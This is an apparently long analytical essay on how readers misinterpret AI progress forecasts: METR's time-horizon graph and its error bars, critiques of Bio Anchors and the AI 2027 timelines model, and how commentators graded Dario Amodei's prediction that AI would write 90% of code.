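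Readers also mistakenly assume that when the time horizon doubles, the need for human workers halves. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix. METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task, so it regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### How precise the 12 hours are

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to help establish an upper limit. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five.

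On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR then tested other choices it could reasonably have made.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
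| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allow for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Most of these changes lower the estimate but leave it within the original interval. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were better. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point where it crossed 50% to longer tasks.

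Readers misread the graph when they treat the difference between horizons of 10 and 12 hours as meaningful. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Witkin's critique and METR's answers

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's measurements. METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but its notes and FAQ address most of his objections.

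Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. In its original paper, METR scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR agrees that AI does worse on messy tasks. This is a good reason to expect shorter horizons in real work, but it does not by itself show that progress on messy tasks is slow.

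Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. He checked 35 of the 46 task families that supplied most of the medium-length tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR later recalculated its results without public tasks, and most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR classed only about 15% of its newer task set as public, a much lower share than Witkin's count would suggest, so the recalculation may still have included some of the tasks that worry him.

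Witkin's most serious objection concerns the human times. METR's original set had about three successful attempts per task, many by people from its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, and Witkin thinks this encouraged them to work slowly. Ho says the pay instead encouraged quick guesses and giving up early, which could explain some of the failures. In a small test on METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired.

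METR accepts that its task times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need. It estimates that 80% of its times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. In METR's tests, random errors of this size had little effect on the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

Some of Witkin's readers replied that even if all the human completion times were too long, the rate of progress would still be right. If every estimate is too long by a factor of five, correcting them moves the whole line down but keeps its slope. Witkin answers that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time, which would make progress look faster than it is.

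By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 4.6 months. If the 4 minutes are right but experts need only a fifth as long for the long tasks, the 12 hours should be 2.4 hours, and the doubling time would be 6.7 months. If the 12 hours should be 40 minutes, an 18-fold error, the doubling time would be 10.5 months. Witkin's objection could therefore change a forecast by years, but his conclusion that the graph is meaningless goes too far, because even with the larger error the horizon grew tenfold in about three years.

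Kwa reports a colleague's related worry that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because the times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the original paper explained that good tasks are costly to make, so METR made roughly the fewest that would give acceptable error bars.

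### Readers' mistakes and flaws in the measurement

One way to tell a reader's mistake from a flaw in the measurement is to ask whether studying METR's explanations would fix the problem. Readers who had studied them would not think that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can work unaided for 12 hours, or that the horizon applies to law or nursing. But METR would still have few timed long tasks, and its human completion times would still come from a small group of people.

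METR is partly responsible for some of these mistakes. Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the original paper does not claim its findings apply to tasks in general, but that posts on social media did. Witkin criticises METR's summary for describing the measure as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, without mentioning software or the 50% success rate. A reader who saw only that sentence would have had little way to know about either limit.

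Even careful readers can wrongly assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on the graph. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to OpenAI o1's 40 minutes was mostly in the easy range, so the graph may make progress in that period look greater than it was.

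### From 12 hours to a working month

People often extend the line to estimate when AI will handle a month of work, or 167 hours. Getting there from 12 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or 3.8 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, which depend on how far back the fit begins. The table counts from early February 2026. Its last column assumes that the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes and doubles at the same rate as the 50% horizon, since METR has found similar trends for both.

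| Start of the fit | Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

A reader who sees only one line through the points would miss this three-year range. News reports can worsen the problem by quoting a single doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that horizons on the original graph doubled every four months, while METR's summary of that graph gave about seven months.

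The starting point is uncertain too. The dates for the 50% horizon would be four to eight months later if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and seven to sixteen months earlier if it was 66 hours. The three doubling times also predate the March correction, while the 12-hour figure includes it. Lowering the newest horizons by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. Over the two years since 2024, that would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to roughly 93 days and delay the first date by about two weeks, so the correction matters much less than the choice of fit.

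None of these dates allows for a change in the trend. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually grows faster than an exponential. It could not usefully fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and the data showed no slowdown. Kwa says there is also a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, and that forecasts like those of the group behind *AI 2027* are very sensitive to this assumption.

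The meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. Most month-long projects involve other people, but METR's tasks at the time included no conversation with a human. A forecaster who predicts a one-month horizon should therefore say whether the AI gets the feedback an employee normally would.

### Exponential growth and logarithmic axes

Psychologists have long known that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people who extend an exponential series by intuition fall far short of the true values, whether they see numbers or a graph.

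*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) tested this with real data in March 2020. Online participants from 43 countries saw three weekly counts of COVID-19 cases from unnamed countries and predicted the next two, with a small payment for accuracy. For the later phase of the outbreaks, the actual counts averaged 17,450 and 55,934, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. Participants expected growth to speed up, but by much less than it did. Those who saw the counts as raw numbers were less biased than those who saw a graph.

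Readers of METR's results may mistake exponential growth for linear growth. The time horizon was about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. Someone who expects it to grow by another 9 hours every six months will predict 30 hours for February 2027, while someone who expects it to quadruple every six months will predict 192 hours. If the exponential trend continues, the first prediction will be far too low.

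Readers can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart with a ruler, but many people read logarithmic axes poorly. In 2020, Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues showed people COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. Those who saw the logarithmic chart understood the course of the pandemic less well and predicted it less accurately. In a Canadian experiment by Semra Sevi and colleagues, however, the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement measures.

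These results suggest that some readers will take METR's straight line to mean that the horizon grows by the same number of hours each year. They may also underestimate the width of the error bars, since a range of 5 to 66 hours looks the same size on a logarithmic axis as a range of 5 to 66 minutes. On a linear chart, readers might instead think that nothing happened before 2025, because if a 12-hour horizon stood 30 centimetres high, GPT-4's 4-minute horizon would be less than 2 millimetres high.

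The experiments provide little evidence about the opposite mistake, trusting an exponential trend for too long. Banerjee and colleagues asked for predictions only two weeks ahead, when cases were still multiplying. If cases had kept growing at the rate between the last two counts, the total would have passed the world's population in another eleven weeks. Readers of an AI chart need to understand exponential growth and ask what might stop it, and a ruler helps only with understanding it.

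### Longer tasks and real research

METR (2026) called its set of tasks nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May it added a notice to the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its latest statement, published on 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

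According to Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The horizon kept rising exponentially on work that a computer can check, but the models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

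Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI has shorter time horizons in real research than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was already about 4 hours in early 2026. Part of the gap may arise because tasks are measured by how long they take humans, and a company's researchers, who know their projects, need less time than METR's hired professionals. Naam thinks this explains at most a tenfold difference and that the gap is growing.

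How fast the time horizon is growing may depend on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because each month's fit uses only two data points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Still, an optimist could accurately cite these measurements as evidence of rapid progress on work that someone will check, and a sceptic could cite them as evidence of slow progress on work that nobody will check.

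## What close readers found in the models behind Bio Anchors and AI 2027

Extending METR's trend line to a one-month horizon is simple, but Bio Anchors and AI 2027, two of the best-known AI timelines of the 2020s, rest on much longer chains of assumptions. Both include enough detail for outsiders to check those assumptions, so there is a record of which weaknesses readers noticed, which they missed, and how much work it took to find them.

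### Bio Anchors and the guess that mattered

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the Bio Anchors report in 2020. She estimated how much computation developers would need to train an AI as capable as a person, using comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected how much computation developers would have each year, based on how much companies would spend, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips. She projected that developers would first have enough computation to train such an AI in about the 2050s.

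In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander revisited the criticisms of Bio Anchors. Many critics had attacked its biological comparisons, some of which were strange. One used the number of calculations performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10^45, and counted only nematode worms because the other animals added a negligible amount. Alexander argues that this hardly matters, because the extreme comparisons cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the predicted date.

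Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such AI has appeared, but he credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AGI would probably arrive before 2050 by one route or another. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly amounted to an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Alexander rejects this objection but accepts the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition, and that estimate turned out to be the guess that mattered most.

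Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year. John Crox compared the model with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that the figure was about 200%. With chips and spending included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the model's 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Covering it takes about 22 years at the slower rate, 12 at the faster one, and 13 if only the algorithmic assumption is corrected.

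Cotra told readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Readers could therefore find this weak point without any mathematics, but many critics focused on the model's comparisons with worms instead. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that she also entered some important quantities as single values rather than ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

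Cotra's forecast of AGI in the 2050s may still prove right. Alexander compares it with what forecasters now expect, not with when AGI actually arrives, and he has a stake in the comparison because he wrote the text of AI 2027.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. The company develops a superhuman AI coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. Humanity survives in only one of the story's two endings.

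*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) matters most for the date among the several research supplements that accompany the story. It estimates when a company will first have a superhuman coder. By its definition, a company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

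The simpler AI 2027 model extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland put the horizon a superhuman coder needs at 10 years of working time, and Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months. The model adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems internally than they have released. It also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. The forecasters ran the model as a simulation, with a range for most of these quantities.

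The forecasters also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

The second model, which Lifland trusts more, starts when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and the job, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. FutureSearch also supplied forecasts for this model and was much more cautious. It thought the feedback gap would take 18 months to close, while Lifland said 6 and Jurkovic 3.

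The table shows the median years for a superhuman coder in April 2025.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment, including factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### Why the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months

A rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last sounds like a modest acceleration. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is

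T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or around the end of 2028 for a forecast that starts in spring 2025.

The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. It affects only how many doublings it takes to reach a given target, and late doublings take almost no time. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, not counting any help from AI in research.

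| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 28 months | 42 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 36 months | 69 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 45 months | 203 months |

An AI that starts with a horizon 60 times shorter becomes a superhuman coder only 8 months later. The same curve greatly reduces the effect of the forecasters' disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it only about 8 months later, compared with 28 months if the doubling time were constant.

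*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, works out the consequences of the rule. A Reddit user had already started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The median would have been later if the simulation had given less weight to the accelerating curve.

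Because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, an AI that can do everything a person can, however long it takes the person, has an infinite horizon by definition. The weakness of this branch of the model is that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on only two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. If each doubling were 5% shorter, the horizon would become infinite in 90 months, and at 15% it would take 30. Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to expect some acceleration but almost none for choosing 10%, and the April version of the model treated that number as certain. When Lifland later allowed for uncertainty about it, his median moved by only a month. Fixing the number at 10% may therefore have done more to make the forecast look too precise than to shift its median.

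### What titotal found by reading and running the code

The program has only about 300 lines, but each of the main problems took a different kind of check to find.

| Problem | What a reader had to do to find it |
|---|---|
| The written reasons don't support the 10% | Compare each reason with the exact rule |
| The horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date | Turn a sentence into an equation |
| The model exaggerates how much AI has sped up research | Run it backwards to 2022 |
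| The simulation ignores the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores | Search the code |
| A widely shared graph doesn't come from the model | Compare it with the model's curves and ask the authors |

The forecasters argued that companies now release systems sooner after training them, and that this supported the case for acceleration. Close reading was enough to show that it counts against acceleration. If companies held earlier systems longer before release, the progress between those systems took longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress looks faster than it was.

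When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. Readers could not have seen this contradiction in the forecast's final graph because the graph begins in 2025.

Readers also could not see the RE-Bench problem in the results. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and used it to predict that AI would match the best humans in 2026. They had to guess where the curve would level off, because they could not work that out from the scores alone. When titotal let a program choose the level, the best fit had AI already near its maximum, far below the best humans. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand instead of either curve. Lifland's dates ranged from September 2025 to January 2031, and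 he told titotal that the fitted curve had "informed" them. titotal first called the write-up false for leaving the dates out, then found them in one of its tables and apologised.

The graph is the problem most readers could have encountered, because the AI 2027 website used it to explain the early date, and versions of it appeared on Alexander's blog and on the Twitter account of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author. It showed an accelerating curve passing close to METR's data. But the model had not produced the curve, the last data point was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two oldest AI models were missing. In the caption, each doubling got 15% easier instead of 10%. Kokotajlo had described a new result as consistent with the prediction in this graph. Lifland now agrees the graph did not represent the model.

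titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030, when the other was still at a few months. Including other plausible stories about the trend gave dates for superhuman coders from 2026 to never. This objection is harder to repair than the mistakes in the graph or the code, because better programming can't make eleven data points choose between the curves.

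### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland had read the critique for errors before it came out, and the authors paid titotal $500. In December 2025 they replied at length in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed to remove the argument about release dates and accepted that they should have checked how the model fitted the past. They also traced the exaggerated effect of AI on research to a bug. In one example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by about nine months.

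Another reader, Peter Johnson, had found problems and received $500. Correcting everything he and titotal had pointed out, and making a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his coauthors describe this as normal for a young field and say that 30% still makes 2027 a serious possibility. Both claims are fair, but a reader who planned around the original 55% was using nearly twice the probability that the same method gave after the corrections.

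The AI Futures Project still defends acceleration and now thinks 45% was too low, partly because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Long tasks also depend heavily on skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. The project answers the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't justify the 10%.

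Lifland had little to go on when he tried to estimate how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. He judged how much harder various increases in the horizon would be, without first working out what his answers would imply. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and the rate stayed constant, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7%, or after 15 months at 30%. He concluded that the original curve probably accelerated too soon, but called his intuitions weak evidence.

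The deeper disagreement is about whether such a model should influence decisions. titotal thinks models need strong theory or a good fit to data before people base their lives on them, and declined to offer an alternative date. Lifland replies that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and that ignoring the subject amounts to assuming AGI is far away. That is a good reason to make an explicit guess, but whether 300 lines of code improve the guess depends on how much of the answer comes from data, which readers could easily overestimate. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

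They also replaced the model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before then is lower. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

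The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most qualitative predictions were on track. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
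| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the scores are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop it from dominating. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The score for how much AI speeds up research was especially low, but a grader explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the authors had graded the scenario again and thought reality was moving 70–90% as fast as it predicted. If everything took that much longer, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028.

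This is a respectable record for such a specific story. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. But correct predictions about revenue or valuations are no evidence for the 10% rule, because the timelines model doesn't use either.

Even the time horizons measured in 2025 could not be used to test the rule. From a start of 15 minutes, constant doubling gives a horizon of 60 minutes after nine months and the accelerating curve gives 65, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error. The two curves differ greatly only in the part of the forecast that nobody can check yet. After 28 months, constant doubling gives about 19 hours and the accelerating curve gives a working month.

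The assessment of time horizons also depends on which curve one compares progress with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph. A reader who remembers the graph could reasonably say that the forecast was too fast, while the authors can reasonably say that the model was on track.

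The end of 2026 should be a better test. By then, the same typical simulation has an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, whereas constant doubling every 4.5 months gives about 6 hours. But METR's tasks may be too short to measure a 120-hour horizon.

Even if the forecast horizon were correct, readers could still disagree about whether an AI with that horizon could do the job. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still have different timelines, because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Errors in the model also don't show that its date is wrong, since a reader may have other reasons to expect an early date.

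### The year in the title

Many people took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction for that year. Its authors reply that they described one plausible course of events, set close to the year they considered most likely. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that 2027 was among the most likely years in all their models.

A forecast's most likely single year can be much earlier than its median. In Lifland's original benchmark-and-gaps model, 2027 was the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, but the median was December 2028 because the 80% interval stretched from December 2025 to after 2050. His overall median was 2030, so he thought a superhuman coder would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. The full AI 2027 scenario was even less likely, since it also required many other details to be right.

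Accounts of Kokotajlo's view differ. titotal wrote that none of the authors had 2027 as their median, while Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, wrote that Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 because of events after publication. By either account, he was less certain than the title *AI 2027* suggests.

A reader who studied the forecast would not have made this mistake, and Astral Codex Ten's launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the authors chose a title with a year and no probability, and far more people will see a title than a table of medians. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published an explanation of how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

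The misreading also affects how people will judge the forecast later. Someone who read it as a promise will call it a failure if 2028 begins without a superhuman coder. But the original time-horizon model gave that outcome about a 45% chance and the corrected model gave it about 70%, so it would favour the corrected version only slightly.

### Who checked, and who saw the corrections

Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, according to its authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of it. The bug and the misleading graph still got through. Johnson's comments led to a revised model dated 7 May 2025, about a month after publication. A critique by titotal, a physicist with modelling experience, followed in June. It took a good deal of spare time, was almost as long as the write-up it criticised, and covered only one of the supplements.

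A reader could have the code and suspect the right assumption without seeing what was wrong with it. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by a reader who had also explored the simulation and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero. That reader still missed how odd the curve was, along with many of the other problems that titotal found.

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, 166,000 watched one interview with the authors, and a YouTube video about the scenario reached millions. The corrections were released with much less publicity. The May revision appeared on the website in June without an announcement, for which Lifland apologised. The disclaimer and the note about the bug appeared in a technical supplement in December, eight months after publication. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the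 original readers saw the corrections, but someone who watched a video in April had no particular reason to look at the supplement in December.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasts with the rigor applied to climate and economic models. For AI 2027, volunteers did much of this work for $500 each. They could do it because its authors had published their code, answered questions and invited criticism, whereas a forecast consisting only of a date and an executive's word would have given them no model to test.

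## How readers judged predictions made by AI developers

The AI Futures Project published a model that volunteers could examine in detail. AI developers usually give readers much less, often just a date, a description of what AI will do by then and a sentence or two of reasons. Three of their predictions can now be compared with at least some evidence. Anthropic's chief executive predicted how much code AI would write, Anthropic predicted when "powerful AI" would arrive, and OpenAI set itself a target date for an "automated research intern". Before readers could judge these predictions, they had to decide what the company had predicted, and they often disagreed.

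### Amodei's prediction about code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

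He gave few reasons for either claim and no probabilities. He said Anthropic was "finding" that such a world was not far off. Earlier in the conversation, he had argued more generally from trends. He said that in 2019, when AI models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and others had predicted that models would help people code within five years. He thought the same trends pointed to models as intelligent as Nobel prize winners in another two to four years, and was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of this.

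Amodei did not mention how much code AI was writing at the time, which would have been useful for his audience to know. More than a year later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its shared codebase before February 2025. If Amodei had his own company in mind, he was predicting a rise from a few percent to 90% in about half a year.

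Amodei's prediction about AI writing code was part of an answer about jobs. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, design it and judge whether it was secure, and that this would make them more productive until AI could do those things too. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, mentioned the work left for programmers and quoted Amodei's word "may". But the caption under his photograph had him saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with Amodei that week and suggested 20–30% of code. He too gave no date or measure for checking who was right.

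### Six verdicts on the 90%

Six months after the speech, the news site Futurism judged the prediction "Not even close" in *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said That in Six...*. The article also gave the deadline for "essentially all" code as three months, when Amodei had said twelve. A reader who relied on it would have thought he was wrong about this second prediction too, though it still had six months to run.

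Also in September 2025, The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude cited industry surveys and distinguished between all code and the code that companies put into production. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of an AI startup, wouldn't have been surprised if AI was at least drafting 90% of frontend code, which produces the part of a website that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for backend code.

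Amodei defended the prediction in an interview that October. He said "that is absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the prediction had probably failed. He was more troubled that Amodei had called the prediction true and had not clearly corrected himself afterwards.

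Greenblatt charitably took the prediction to be about Anthropic alone. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and added that measures such as the number of lines of code were not relevant, so her verdict could stand even if AI had written 90% of all lines by September.

John Gruber, a technology writer, gave the most favorable judgment a year after the speech. He had marked the prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it. But in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he wrote that AI may well have generated 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. He faulted Amodei only for being "too facile", because AI was mostly writing programs that nobody would have written before.

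The table shows the figures that these readers and Anthropic have given.

| Whose code | What counts | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | All code | September 2025 | About 40% | Claude, quoted by The Information |
| Everyone's | Code in production | September 2025 | 20–25% | Claude, quoted by The Information |
| Anthropic's | Merged code | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
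| Anthropic's | All useful code, including scripts run once | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Everyone's | All lines | March 2026 | Perhaps 90% or more | Daring Fireball |
| Anthropic's | Merged code | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

These figures vary in quality. Claude's are a chatbot's summary of surveys, Greenblatt's are estimates from an outsider with good contacts, and Gruber's is a guess. Only the last figure comes from a source that could count the code, and that source has a stake in the answer.

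### Whose code, which measure and which date

No figures for September 2025 support Amodei's prediction if it was about all the world's code. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions by American users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the prediction was about Anthropic's code, its accuracy depends on whether scripts that engineers run once and throw away count. Greenblatt thinks most people would not count them, and Amodei gave no sign that he was counting them.

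Judging by Anthropic's later figures, the prediction seems to have been too early rather than absurd. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that AI was writing 70–90% of the company's code, and by May it was writing over 80% of merged code. If "over 80%" means less than 90%, the prediction was still unfulfilled at Anthropic eight months after its deadline. How much the delay matters depends on the reader. A teenager choosing a degree in 2025 would have lost little by expecting the change a year too early, but a manager who stopped hiring programmers that March might have been short of them by the autumn.

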